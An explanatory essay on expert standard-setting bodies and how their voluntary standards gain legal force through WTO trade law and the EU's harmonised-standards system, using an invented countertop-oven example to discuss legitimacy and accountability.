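# Expert standard-setting bodies whose standards carry legal weight: legitimacy and accountability

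## Standard-setting bodies and the questions raised about them

A standard-setting body is a private, public or mixed organisation that develops and adopts standards. Standards are documents that set rules or characteristics for products, processes, services or tests, and nobody has a formal duty to follow them. Committees of unelected experts write them for food additives, electrical plugs, bank capital, company accounts and, in recent years, AI systems. But governments have attached consequences to some standards, so a firm that departs from one may have its goods held at a border or lose an easy way of proving that it has obeyed the law. Lawyers study how standards acquire these effects, and political theorists ask whether the committees deserve the influence they gain as a result.

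The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade distinguishes standards, which are voluntary, from technical regulations, which are mandatory government rules on product characteristics or related processes (Charnovitz 2002, *International Standards and the WTO*). The treaty defines a standard more narrowly than everyday usage does. It leaves out services and covers only documents from a "recognized body". Charnovitz, a trade lawyer, rejects the second limit because new bodies without recognition can also affect trade. He also counts the mandatory rules in environmental treaties as standards. That suits his purpose, but it blurs the line between voluntary and mandatory rules, which matters here because the puzzle is how texts with no legal force of their own acquire some.

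Conformity assessment is any procedure for checking whether a product or process meets a standard or technical regulation. Examples are sampling, laboratory testing, inspection and certification. A legal hook is a provision of a law, treaty or contract that attaches consequences to following or ignoring a standard. For example, a hospital's purchase contract contains a legal hook if it requires the supplier to deliver beds that meet a named standard.

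### The main bodies

The bodies differ most in who their members are. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards on subjects from freight containers to quality management. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country, which are government agencies in some countries and private associations in others. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes standards for electrical and electronic equipment. According to its own description on the Geneva Internet Platform, the IEC coordinates more than 20,000 experts and serves over 170 countries. Each member country takes part through a National Committee and has one vote.

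Europe has two regional counterparts. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, covers most products and services, and its members are national standards bodies. CENELEC covers electrical products and services, and its members are national electrotechnical committees. Companies, public authorities and research organisations join a third body, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), directly.

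Two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission, in which states write food standards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), made up of governments and two regional organisations, issues recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors, who agree on rules such as how much capital a bank must hold. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) consists of individual experts, appointed by the trustees of a private foundation, who write the accounting rules that companies in many countries use.

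Charnovitz considers the varying mixture of public and private initiative the most salient feature of international standards. Because of this mixture, no single account of authority fits all the bodies. A government delegate to Codex can claim to speak for a state, while an IASB member can claim expertise and independence but no mandate from any electorate.

### How a voluntary limit gains force

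In an invented example of the usual sequence, people burn their hands when they brush against the hot metal outer walls of small countertop ovens.

1. **Somebody asks for a standard.** Parliament has passed an act under which household appliances must be safe. The act contains no temperatures, so the ministry that administers it asks the national standards body for a standard on hot surfaces.
2. **A committee drafts it.** Engineers from oven makers and testing laboratories meet for two years with an official and a consumer advocate. They agree that no outer wall may exceed 65 °C after an hour at full heat, and they specify where the tester must place the sensor. They adopt the text by consensus, which in standards bodies means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues and does not require unanimity.
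3. **A law points to it.** The ministry issues a regulation that tells inspectors to treat any oven meeting the standard as safe. That provision is the legal hook.
4. **A firm that ignores it bears a cost.** A maker whose oven reaches 70 °C commits no offence by that fact alone. It does have to convince the inspector by other evidence that the oven is safe, and it pays for the tests.

Real cases depart from this pattern. Manufacturers often ask for a standard themselves, and a hook in a treaty may bind governments instead of firms. A standard can also impose costs without any hook. Charnovitz observes that private bodies have no jurisdiction over governments or companies, which follow standards out of self-interest and not legal compulsion. Producers still have an economic motive to comply once buyers expect it, and he cites international accounting standards as an example. Retailers might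 refuse the 70 °C oven even if the ministry had done nothing. A hook adds state power to any existing market pressure.

### Measurement and acceptable risk

The number 65 comes partly from measurement. Laboratories can find out how hot a wall gets and how often a one-second touch at a given temperature burns skin. Suppose a country has one million of these ovens and people accidentally touch each one twice a year, or two million touches a year in total. Suppose also that the laboratories and manufacturers supply the following figures, which are invented for this example.

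| Highest wall temperature | Chance that a touch causes a burn | Burns per year | Added cost per oven, against the 75 °C design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 °C | 1 in 200 | 10,000 | none |
| 65 °C | 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 | €2 |
| 55 °C | 1 in 20,000 | 100 | €11 |

If an oven lasts five years, lowering the limit from 75 °C to 65 °C costs buyers €2 million and prevents 45,000 burns, or about €44 per burn. Lowering it further to 55 °C costs another €9 million and prevents 4,500 more burns, at €2,000 each. The committee cannot choose a limit from these figures alone, because whether €2,000 is too much to prevent a burn depends on how bad the burn is, who pays and who gets hurt. Every buyer would pay for the extra insulation, while the people burned are cooks and small children who had no say in the purchase. If the committee chooses 65 °C, it accepts about a thousand burns a year, even if no member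 says so.

The test method involves choices of the same kind. A one-second touch may suit an adult with quick reflexes, but a toddler may take longer to let go. A committee that tested for three seconds would find more burns at every temperature and would probably set a lower limit. Laboratories may also disagree. If their estimates of the burn risk at 65 °C ranged from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected number of burns would be between 500 and 2,000 a year, and the committee would have to decide whether to plan for the higher figure.

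Many standards raise no such difficulty. Charnovitz gives the example of paper size, where the exact definition matters less than everyone using the same one. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, similarly argue that the rule of the road serves only to coordinate drivers, and that people are unlikely to disagree about which side to choose. They contrast it with global institutions, where all parties may agree that they need an institution but prefer different ones because their interests and moral views differ. The oven limit resembles the second case, since makers and parents both want a common limit but want different numbers.

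Elected representatives and the ministry that answers to them act at step one, when they ask for safe ovens, and at step three, when they give the finished text legal effect. The problem is that at step two, unelected people decide how many burns to accept.

Parliament could avoid this by writing 65 °C into the act, but it would then need the engineers' knowledge and would have to amend the act whenever oven design changed. It could instead set a tolerable number of burns and let the committee work out the temperature. That would return the largest choice to elected representatives, though the committee would still choose how long the test touch lasts and which estimate to rely on. The ministry can refuse to refer to the standard, but to refuse for good reasons it needs officials who can check the committee's work, and a shortage of such officials is one reason for asking a committee.

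### Legitimacy and accountability

Buchanan and Keohane call an institution legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and legitimate in the normative sense when it actually has that right. They define ruling to include issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by attaching costs to non-compliance, benefits to compliance, or both. They had in mind institutions such as the WTO and the United Nations Security Council. A standards committee only partly fits the definition, because it writes the rule and leaves others to attach the cost. In the oven case, the committee and the ministry rule jointly, so any assessment of the committee's legitimacy must also consider the legal provision that gives its standard force.

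Whether people accept a committee's authority is a separate question from whether it deserves acceptance. Oven makers may be content with a committee because their own engineers fill it, and the public may distrust one that has worked fairly and well. Wide use of a standard does not show that a committee has either kind of legitimacy, since a firm may comply only to get past the inspector. Buchanan and Keohane hold that legitimacy cannot be reduced to such self-interest. They look for moral reasons to comply that do not depend on approving of the particular rule. A club member who has agreed to the club's rules, for example, has reason to follow one that she thinks useless. Similarly, an oven engineer who would have preferred 60 °C recognises the committee's authority in this sense if she accepts 65 °C because of how the committee chose it. Buchanan and Keohane also demand less of a legitimate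 institution than of a just one. If institutions had to be fully just, people would disagree too much about what justice requires to give any of them common support, and progress towards justice itself needs institutions that work.

What could give a body this standing is a matter on which rival theories differ. A common vocabulary for the possible grounds comes from the study of the European Union. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two, as Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, reports:

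- Input legitimacy rests on participation by the people, chiefly through elections.
- Output legitimacy rests on how well the resulting laws and rules solve problems for the people.

Schmidt argued that input and output legitimacy left out what happens between the two, which she called throughput legitimacy. It depends on how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the process is. A later article, *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt, 2019), describes input, output and throughput legitimacy as political, performance and procedural legitimacy, respectively.

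Schmidt also argued that good policy results can make up for thin participation, and strong participation for mediocre results, but that in the public's eyes a good process makes up for neither. A corrupt or biased process, however, damages confidence in both participation and results. If she is right, a standards body cannot answer a complaint that consumers had no voice, or that too many people suffer burns, by pointing to its good procedures. But she was writing about how a polity with elections justifies itself, and her claim concerns public perception, so applying it to technical committees is conjecture.

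The vocabulary also needs some adjustment for standards. No electorate chooses a committee, so the question of input becomes who takes part and on whose behalf. Schmidt counts consultation with organised interests inside the process as throughput, and separates it from the pressure that the same groups put on elected representatives. A consumer advocate's seat on the oven committee could thus count as either input or throughput. The test of output for the oven standard is whether burns fall at a price that people find reasonable. The test of throughput includes whether outsiders could read the draft and whether members disclosed who paid them.

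Accountability, which Schmidt places within throughput, is easy to confuse with openness. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defined it more strictly, as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single person such as a minister. Scholars disagree about whether the possibility of sanctions belongs in the definition. Bovens thinks it does, because without it an actor merely supplies information, but he prefers the word "consequences" because it also covers informal penalties and even rewards. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman who exposes mismanagement may have to rely on parliament to press the minister.

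Two familiar remedies do not meet this definition. Publishing the committee's minutes provides transparency, which gives a forum material to examine but does not guarantee that any forum will examine it. Inviting public comment on a draft is participation, which comes before the decision, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense requires justification of past conduct.

Individual members of the committee may be accountable to somebody even if the committee as a whole is accountable to no one. Bovens notes that interest groups may have to account to their own members for the positions they take in deliberations, and the same can be true of an engineer whose employer sends her to the committee, reads her reports and can replace her. If burns stay frequent after the oven standard takes effect, the ministry can impose a consequence by withdrawing its reference to the text. But the ministry is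 a forum only if the committee also has a duty to explain its figure when officials ask, and nothing in the four steps creates that duty.

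## How world trade law gives international standards legal force

When a government writes a mandatory rule on a subject covered by an international standard, world trade law usually requires it to base the rule on that standard. If it does not, another government can take it to a WTO panel. These duties fall on governments, so a firm that ignores an international standard breaks no WTO rule. A government that leaves a product unregulated breaks none either.

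Two WTO treaties that took effect in 1995 contain these duties. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) covers technical regulations for industrial and agricultural products. The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement) covers measures against pests, diseases and unsafe food. A limit on pesticide residues in tinned fish comes under the SPS Agreement, while a rule about which name may appear on the tin comes under the TBT Agreement. Trade in services, which may include much AI software, has a separate treaty with looser language on standards.

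A dispute begins with consultations between the two governments. If these fail, a panel, usually of three people, hears the case. Until December 2019, either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal with seven seats. Its interpretations of the two treaties still guide panels and negotiators.

### Using a standard as the basis for a regulation

Under Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement, governments that need a technical regulation must use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, "as a basis" for it. The duty also covers standards that are nearly finished. Governments may depart from a standard if it would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate objective, for instance because of climate, geography or technological problems. Legitimate objectives include, among others, national security, the prevention of deceptive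 practices, and the protection of health, safety and the environment.

Suppose that an international standard sets the 65 °C limit for countertop ovens from the earlier example, and that one country wants to require 55 °C. In that example's invented figures, a 65 °C limit leaves a thousand burns a year. If the country's parliament has decided to tolerate no more than a hundred, the international standard cannot achieve that objective, and the government has a good argument for departing from it. If parliament has asked only for fewer burns, an exporting country can reply that the standard already achieves this. The government's case therefore depends largely on how precisely it has stated its aim. The treaty's preamble recognises that countries may protect health at the levels they consider appropriate, but this gives little support to a government that never chose a level.

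Article 2.5 requires a panel to presume that a regulation creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues one of the objectives the treaty lists by name and accords with the relevant international standards. The complaining country can rebut this presumption with evidence. The presumption also applies only to complaints about unnecessary obstacles. A government that copied the 65 °C limit but enforced it only against foreign ovens would still breach the separate rule against discrimination.

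Following an international standard also spares a government several procedural steps. If its draft regulation departs from the standard and may significantly affect trade, the government has to publish an early notice, notify other members through the WTO Secretariat, supply the draft on request and take written comments into account. For a ministry with few engineers, copying the standard is easy and safe, and this probably shapes more regulations than the threat of a lawsuit does.

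The treaty has parallel rules on testing. Under Article 5.4, governments that require proof of conformity must base their procedures on international guides where these exist, unless the guides are inappropriate for them. Under Article 12.4, developing countries should not be expected to use international standards, including test methods, that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs.

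### Food, animal and plant health

In the SPS Agreement, the drafters named the bodies whose standards count:

- The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets them for food safety, including additives, contaminants and residues of pesticides and veterinary drugs.
- The International Office of Epizootics, now called the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), sets them for animal health.
- For plant health, they come from organisations working under the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty against the spread of plant pests.

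For anything else, the SPS Committee, on which every WTO member sits, may identify further organisations, provided that all members can join them.

Once one of these bodies has adopted a standard, Article 3 gives a government three options. The WTO's Appellate Body worked out how they differ in *EC – Hormones* (1998). The United States and Canada brought the case against the European Communities (as the EU was then known in the WTO) over a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones.

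| Option | What the government does | What follows in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Conform to the standard (Article 3.2) | Adopts the standard completely | The panel presumes that the measure is lawful, and the complainant may rebut this |
| Base the measure on the standard (Article 3.1) | Adopts some elements of it | No presumption, but the complainant must still make the initial case |
| Go further (Article 3.3) | Sets a higher level of protection | The measure must rest on a risk assessment |

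The panel had read "based on" to mean "conform to". Under that reading, a government that adapted a Codex text would have had to justify the result as an exception, and the standard would have been close to binding law. The Appellate Body held that the panel's reading was an error. It also held that choosing a higher level of protection is a right in itself, not an exception to a general duty.

A government that uses this right must have a risk assessment. For food, that means evaluating the potential for harm to health from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms. The Communities argued that Article 3.3 let them act without a risk assessment, because it separately permits stricter measures with "a scientific justification". The WTO's Appellate Body conceded that the article was poorly drafted and seemed to describe two situations, but held that both required one.

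The Appellate Body then interpreted the requirement for a risk assessment generously. One expert had estimated the risk at between zero and one in a million, and the panel had dismissed this as not a scientifically identified risk. The Appellate Body held that a panel cannot demand a minimum size of risk. Governments may rely on an assessment carried out by another country or an international organisation, and they may consider how people actually live as well as laboratory results. But the assessment must reasonably support the measure, and the European ban failed this test. The studies the Communities cited showed that hormones in general could cause cancer, but they did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle.

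When the scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 also allows a government to adopt a provisional measure based on what it knows, as long as it seeks better information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

### Two close votes in Codex

The Codex Commission was divided over the hormone standards behind that case. Its members rejected them in 1991, when a Codex standard was a recommendation that governments could accept or reject. They voted again in July 1995, six months after the WTO's SPS Agreement took effect, and adopted the standards by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. By then one government could cite a Codex standard against another, and the United States began its case the following January. The panel held that it did not need to consider whether members had adopted the standards by consensus or by a narrow majority. The SPS Agreement requires only that Codex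 established them.

The vote on ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, was even closer. In July 2012 Codex adopted residue limits for it by 69 votes to 67.

The legal consequences follow from Article 3. A country that sets its own limits at the Codex figures is presumed under Article 3.2 to comply with the SPS Agreement. A country that bans ractopamine has a stricter measure, so exporters can ask for its reasons and then demand to see its risk assessment. Even before the vote, a government with a ban and no science behind it was open to challenge, because Article 5.1 requires a risk assessment for SPS measures whether or not a standard exists. The vote mainly gave exporters a benchmark. A panel would now compare the ban with a limit that an international body had accepted as safe, and the outvoted governments would have to explain why they needed more protection.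 The European Union has kept its ban, and no WTO panel has ruled on it.

A majority of two is a weak basis for a rule that exporters can cite against the whole membership, but requiring consensus would let any importing country block a standard that threatened its own restrictions. Neither the hormone nor the ractopamine limits would have passed under that requirement. The SPS Agreement helps outvoted countries only if their objection concerns health. A country whose citizens reject drug-fed meat because they care about the animals or find the meat distasteful cannot easily express those reasons in a risk assessment, so its best chance to press that objection was before the vote.

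### Consensus and contradiction in the sardines case

In *EC – Sardines* (2002), Peru challenged a European Communities regulation that allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as preserved sardines. Peru exported a related fish, *Sardinops sagax*, and relied on a 1978 Codex standard that let sellers call it sardines if they added a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines". The Communities argued unsuccessfully that only standards adopted by consensus counted under the TBT Agreement.

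The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, ruling that the TBT Agreement does not require international standards to be adopted by consensus. An explanatory note in the agreement acknowledges that international bodies work by consensus, but adds that the agreement also covers documents not based on consensus. The negotiators took much of their vocabulary from a guide by ISO and the IEC that includes consensus in its definition of a standard. They left the word out of their own definition, and the Appellate Body inferred that they did so deliberately. It stressed that standard-setting bodies could still require consensus for their own purposes: "That is not for us to decide." Under this ruling, a text adopted over strong opposition can acquire the same legal weight as one that everybody accepted.

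The case also clarified what it means to use a standard "as a basis" for a regulation. The Communities argued that a "rational relationship" between the two was enough. The Appellate Body said the relationship must be very strong and very close, and that at a minimum the two must not contradict each other. A government must also take account of every part of the standard that bears on the regulation's subject. The Communities maintained that their regulation dealt only with *Sardina pilchardus* and so did not concern other fish. The Appellate Body rejected this, comparing it to claiming that a minimum driving age of 16 does not concern anyone younger. It did not decide whether "as a basis" in the TBT Agreement means exactly the same as "based on" in the SPS Agreement.

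The Communities won on the burden of proof, although they lost the case. The panel had required them to prove that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate for their aims of market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition, reasoning that a complainant cannot be expected to spell out another government's objectives. The WTO's Appellate Body reversed this, ruling that Peru had to show both that the regulation was not based on the standard and that the standard would serve the Communities' aims. Complainants can obtain the information they need because Article 2.5 obliges governments to explain their regulations on request. Peru doubted that governments would answer fully, but the Appellate Body replied that it had to assume they would act in good faith.

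Peru had met the burden anyway. The European case depended on the claim that consumers understood "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*, and the panel had found no proof of this for most member states. In a closer case, who bears the burden could decide the outcome, since a government that departs from a standard for a plausible reason keeps its regulation if the evidence is evenly balanced.

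### The six principles and the dolphin-safe label

The TBT Agreement contains no list of approved bodies. An international body, for its purposes, is one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. In 2000 the TBT Committee, which like the SPS Committee includes every member, adopted a decision by consensus on how such bodies should work. It contains six principles:

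1. **Transparency.** Bodies should publish their work programmes, drafts and final texts, and give outsiders time to comment.
2. **Openness.** Membership should be open without discrimination to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, at every stage of the work.
3. **Impartiality and consensus.** All of them should have a meaningful chance to contribute, the process should not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and procedures should seek consensus.
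4. **Effectiveness and relevance.** Standards should meet regulatory and market needs and keep up with science.
5. **Coherence.** Bodies should avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
6. **Development dimension.** Bodies should help developing countries to take part in practice.

The panel in *EC – Sardines* regarded the decision as no more than "a policy statement of preference". The WTO's Appellate Body gave it much more weight in *US – Tuna II* (2012). Mexico argued that American restrictions on "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna should have followed the definition that the parties to the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP) had adopted for fishing in the eastern tropical Pacific. The panel in this case accepted that definition as a relevant international standard, but found that Mexico had not shown that it would meet American aims at the level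 of protection the United States had chosen.

The question on appeal was what makes a standard international. The Appellate Body held that the body approving it must have "recognized activities in standardization" and be open to all WTO members. It interpreted these terms using the 2000 decision, which all WTO members had adopted by consensus. It classified the decision as a "subsequent agreement" between the parties, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take into account.

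This ruling made openness a strict condition. A body must be open throughout the development of a standard, and accession rules that disadvantage some members, even only in practice, count against it. Countries could join the AIDCP only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them. Mexico called the invitation a formality, but the Appellate Body held that this would be true only if an invitation followed automatically whenever a country expressed interest, which Mexico had not shown. The AIDCP was therefore not an international body, and its definition could not serve as a benchmark under Article 2.4. The United States still lost the dispute because its labelling rules treated Mexican tuna less favourably.

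A body that follows the other principles can use that as evidence that WTO members recognise its work. Wide participation also helps, but recognition by the participants alone may not be enough, since the resulting duties fall on every WTO member. Setting standards need not be a body's main business, and a body that has developed only one standard may still qualify. *Tuna* (2012), a commentary from the month of the ruling, explains that the Appellate Body allowed many kinds of body to qualify but examined their procedures more carefully before giving their standards legal effect. It justified this scrutiny by pointing to the obligations and privileges that come with an international standard. Legal force thus came to depend partly on an open process, which the ministry in the oven example never required of its committee.

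The Appellate Body did not decide whether an international standard must also rest on consensus, because the appeal did not require it to. It had found no such requirement in the sardines ruling, but that finding is in tension with the third principle. If a standard passed by 69 votes to 67, a country defending a regulation against it could invoke that principle under the TBT Agreement. The argument would be much weaker under the SPS Agreement, because that treaty names Codex. A standard adopted by a close Codex vote may therefore have more legal weight if it concerns a residue than if it concerns a label.

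Openness in this sense is also a right to join, but a country may lack the money or experts to use it. The WTO's TBT Agreement addresses this with two modest duties. Article 12.5 requires governments to take what reasonable measures they can to have international bodies organised for representative participation. Article 11.2 requires them, if asked, to give other members, especially developing countries, technical assistance with taking part in those bodies, on mutually agreed terms.

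### Treaty guidelines as standards

From 2012, Australia required tobacco companies to sell cigarettes in drab packs without logos. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia, among others, challenged the law. Australia tried to obtain the presumption of Article 2.5 by relying on guidelines recommending that governments consider plain packaging. The parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty had adopted these guidelines, but no standards body had written them.

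The treaty definition of a standard includes documents that provide "guidelines" for products, so the text's name did not disqualify it. But a standard must also be "for common and repeated use", and the panel in *Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging* (2018) was not persuaded that the guidelines amounted to a standard for plain packaging. Australia therefore had no presumption to rely on. It still won, because the complainants failed to prove that the law restricted trade more than necessary, and the Appellate Body upheld the result in June 2020. A presumption might have spared Australia part of the dispute over evidence that plain packs reduce smoking.

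### Private labels

Many labels that affect trade come from organisations with no government members. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), whose members include environmental groups, companies and individuals, sets rules for managing forests and has certifiers check that they are followed. An exporter of uncertified timber may lose customers abroad even if no foreign government bars its wood. Lawyers disagree about whether WTO rules apply to such a scheme, and no panel has decided the question.

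The WTO's TBT Agreement includes a Code of Good Practice for standardising bodies, which non-governmental bodies can also accept. Bodies that accept the code agree to avoid unnecessary obstacles to trade, to use international standards as a basis for their own, and to allow at least 60 days for comments on drafts. Governments must take whatever reasonable measures they can to make the non-governmental bodies in their territory comply, even those that have not accepted the code. If a government fails to achieve satisfactory results and another country's trade suffers significantly, the second country can bring a dispute.

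The opposing case starts from the definition of a standard, which requires approval by a "recognized body". Many private schemes may not come from one. Even if the FSC qualifies, "reasonable measures" may amount to little where a government has no power over a private association. Public purchasing doesn't easily bring private schemes under the TBT Agreement either, because Article 1.4 excludes specifications that governments write for their own purchases. A ministry that buys only certified timber is therefore subject to the separate rules on procurement.

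*US – Tuna II* strengthened the argument that private schemes are standardising bodies, since it set a low threshold for activity in standardisation. It gives less support to the claim that their rules are international standards, which governments would then have to use as a basis for regulation. The FSC's private members are not obviously the "relevant bodies" of WTO members. An exporter might well want the FSC to be subject to the code but oppose giving FSC rules international status.

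The same dispute has arisen over food. In 2005 Saint Vincent and the Grenadines complained in the SPS Committee about private farm requirements that British supermarkets applied to bananas. Under Article 13 of the WTO's SPS Agreement, governments must take reasonable measures to ensure that "non-governmental entities" comply with the agreement. Governments that regard supermarkets as such entities read this as a duty to act. Others reply that the agreement concerns official measures. Its definition of such measures does list laws, decrees and regulations first. The Committee's decision on "Actions Regarding SPS-Related Private Standards" (reprinted in WTO 2021) provides mainly for exchanging information. Later attempts to agree on a definition of a private standard stalled.

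### Enforcement since December 2019

A WTO ruling does not strike down a national law, but if the losing government refuses to comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate with tariffs. After *EC – Hormones* the European Communities kept their ban, and in 1999 arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against trade worth 116.8 million US dollars a year and Canada against 11.3 million Canadian dollars. So even when the system worked fully, a rich importer could ignore a standard set by a narrow Codex majority if it was willing to accept tariffs on its exports.

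WTO dispute settlement has been weaker since 11 December 2019, when the Appellate Body was left with one member, too few to hear appeals, which require three. The United States had blocked new appointments, accusing the body of exceeding its mandate. The last member left in November 2020, and the seats are still empty in 2026. WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal against it is pending, so a losing government can stop a case by filing an appeal that no one can hear. Panama did this in 2025, after a panel ruled against its restrictions on food from Costa Rica.

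Some losing governments still accept rulings. In 2022 Costa Rica accepted a ruling in an SPS case against its restrictions on Mexican avocados. In 2024 the European Union accepted a report on its treatment of palm oil in biofuels, in a dispute with Malaysia largely about the TBT Agreement. The European Union, China, Japan, Canada, Brazil and others have also agreed that arbitrators will hear appeals in disputes between them, but the United States and India have not joined. The duties in Article 2.4 and Article 3 are the same for every WTO member, but how far a country can enforce them now depends on which member it brings a complaint against. The closure also leaves no tribunal with general authority to resolve the doubt about consensus, although WTO members could still settle it by adopting a binding interpretation of the treaty.

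The two committees, which never depended on the Appellate Body, put day-to-day pressure on governments to follow international standards. Governments notify them of thousands of draft measures a year and use the meetings to question each other about particular ones. An official who has to defend a departure from a Codex or ISO standard at meeting after meeting may find it easier to amend the draft. The SPS Committee also has a voluntary procedure, listed in the WTO collection, for helping two members resolve a specific problem.

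Under Article 12 of the WTO's SPS Agreement, the SPS Committee is also meant to monitor how governments use the listed standards and to collect their reasons for not applying them, in particular whether they find a standard too lax. It may then invite Codex, WOAH or the IPPC bodies to re-examine a standard in light of those reasons. This gives governments a formal way to send objections back to the bodies that wrote the standard. It falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense, because the Committee can only invite a review and the treaty attaches no consequence to a refusal.

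## How European Union law gives private standards legal effect

The WTO treaties place duties on governments, while European Union law gives some standards a more direct effect on firms. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard and then lists it in the *Official Journal*, the EU's gazette, authorities in every member state must presume that a product made to that standard meets the legal requirements it covers. About 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards support EU law in this way, according to figures in *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, an article from the Romanian news outlet Gândul.

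### The New Approach and its successor

Until the mid-1980s, the European Communities tried to align national product rules by writing the technical detail into directives, which are laws that each member state carries out through its own legislation. Ministers had to agree unanimously on that detail, and a directive on a single type of product could take many years. On 7 May 1985 they adopted a resolution that divided the work differently. Lawyers call it the New Approach, and it has four parts:

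- EU legislation states only essential requirements, meaning the results that a product must achieve for safety and other public interests.
- Private standards bodies write the technical specifications that describe how to achieve those results.
- The specifications remain voluntary.
- National authorities presume that products made to the specifications meet the essential requirements. A manufacturer who works differently has to prove that its product meets them.

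An essential requirement can be very general. The EU directive on low-voltage electrical equipment, which covers the countertop ovens in the earlier example, requires that equipment not produce temperatures that would cause a danger. It leaves both the temperature limit and the test method to a standard. *The harmonized standards before the ECJ*, a case note on the New Approach in court, describes the bodies that write these standards as private organisations of experts and business representatives.

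In 2008 the EU built the New Legislative Framework on the same division of labour. It added common rules for accrediting test laboratories, checking goods already on sale and using the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. It also supplied model clauses that legislators copy into new product laws, so laws on toys, lifts, medical devices and AI systems now follow the arrangement for ovens, with variations.

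### From request to citation

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, which has applied since January 2013, sets out how the Commission obtains harmonised standards. It defines a harmonised standard as a European standard that a European standards body has adopted at the Commission's request, for the application of EU harmonisation legislation. The Commission can make such requests only to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

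When the Commission wants a harmonised standard, for example on how hot the outer walls of countertop ovens may get, it announces the plan in its annual work programme unless the matter is urgent. It consults experts in the sector, the three bodies, and the EU-funded groups representing consumers, workers, the environment and small firms. Then it submits the draft request to a committee of member-state representatives, who can block it by a qualified majority. The finished request sets a deadline and specifies what the standard must contain. In the oven request, the Commission could set a tolerable number of burns or leave that choice to the engineers.

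CENELEC has one month to accept or refuse the Commission's request to draft a standard. Under a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standards bodies may make that decision or adopt the final text. If the Commission helps fund the drafting, it normally pays a lump sum, on condition that the standard is delivered on time and that small firms, consumers and other social interests are appropriately represented. While CENELEC is working on the standard, national standards bodies may not do anything that would prejudice the result, such as publishing a rival limit.

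The Commission then has to assess, together with CENELEC, whether the text complies with the request. The Regulation contains no test for this, but in practice outside experts under contract to the Commission, known as HAS consultants (for "harmonised standards"), check drafts against a checklist. Among other things, they check whether each clause stays within the request and whether a laboratory could verify it objectively. They also look for undated references to other documents, because a later edition could change the standard's legal effect without a Commission decision. Finally, they check the annex that matches the standard's clauses to the essential requirements.

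Such a checklist will catch a clause that nobody can test, but is less likely to catch a limit that is too lax, since a 65 °C limit is clear and measurable whether or not a thousand burns a year are too many. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, wants the Commission to replace the consultants with a permanent multidisciplinary assessment team, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*.

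If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish a reference to it in the *Official Journal* without delay, giving its number and title but not its text. This publication, called citation, starts the presumption of conformity, and national standards bodies must withdraw any conflicting standards within a reasonable time. CENELEC can sell a harmonised standard that the Commission has not cited, and firms can follow it, as with any other European standard, but inspectors need not presume that products meeting it comply with the law.

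### Declining the standard

The presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an inspector must find evidence of danger before acting against an oven built to the cited standard. The maker of the 70 °C oven must provide technical documents with its own analysis of the hazards, a description of the design it chose to deal with them, and supporting test results. It signs the same declaration of conformity as its competitors but bears more risk if an inspector disagrees.

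For ovens, nobody outside the company has to approve that analysis beforehand. Other product laws are stricter. Under the EU's Toy Safety Directive, a toymaker can check its own design only if it applies harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, it must have a sample examined by a notified body, which is an independent laboratory or certifier designated by a government.

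Harmonised standards are formally voluntary, since the Regulation defines every standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory", but three facts make that description contestable. First, a small firm may have no realistic alternative, because developing and defending its own test method costs more than following the common one. Second, the standard also affects people who never chose it, since a member state that wants cooler ovens generally cannot keep out those that meet the cited limit. Third, legislators removed the choice in the construction sector. Under Regulation 305/2011, once a harmonised standard covered a building product and a transition period had passed, manufacturers could draw up the required declaration of performance only by using that standard.

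### Formal objections

A member state or the European Parliament can object that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The objector sends the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission consults a committee of national representatives or other experts in the sector. The Commission can then refuse to cite the standard, cite it with a restriction, or withdraw or restrict an existing citation. It might keep the oven standard in the *Official Journal* but exclude the clause on wall temperature, so that manufacturers would have to prove separately that their walls are safe. It may also ask CENELEC to revise the standard.

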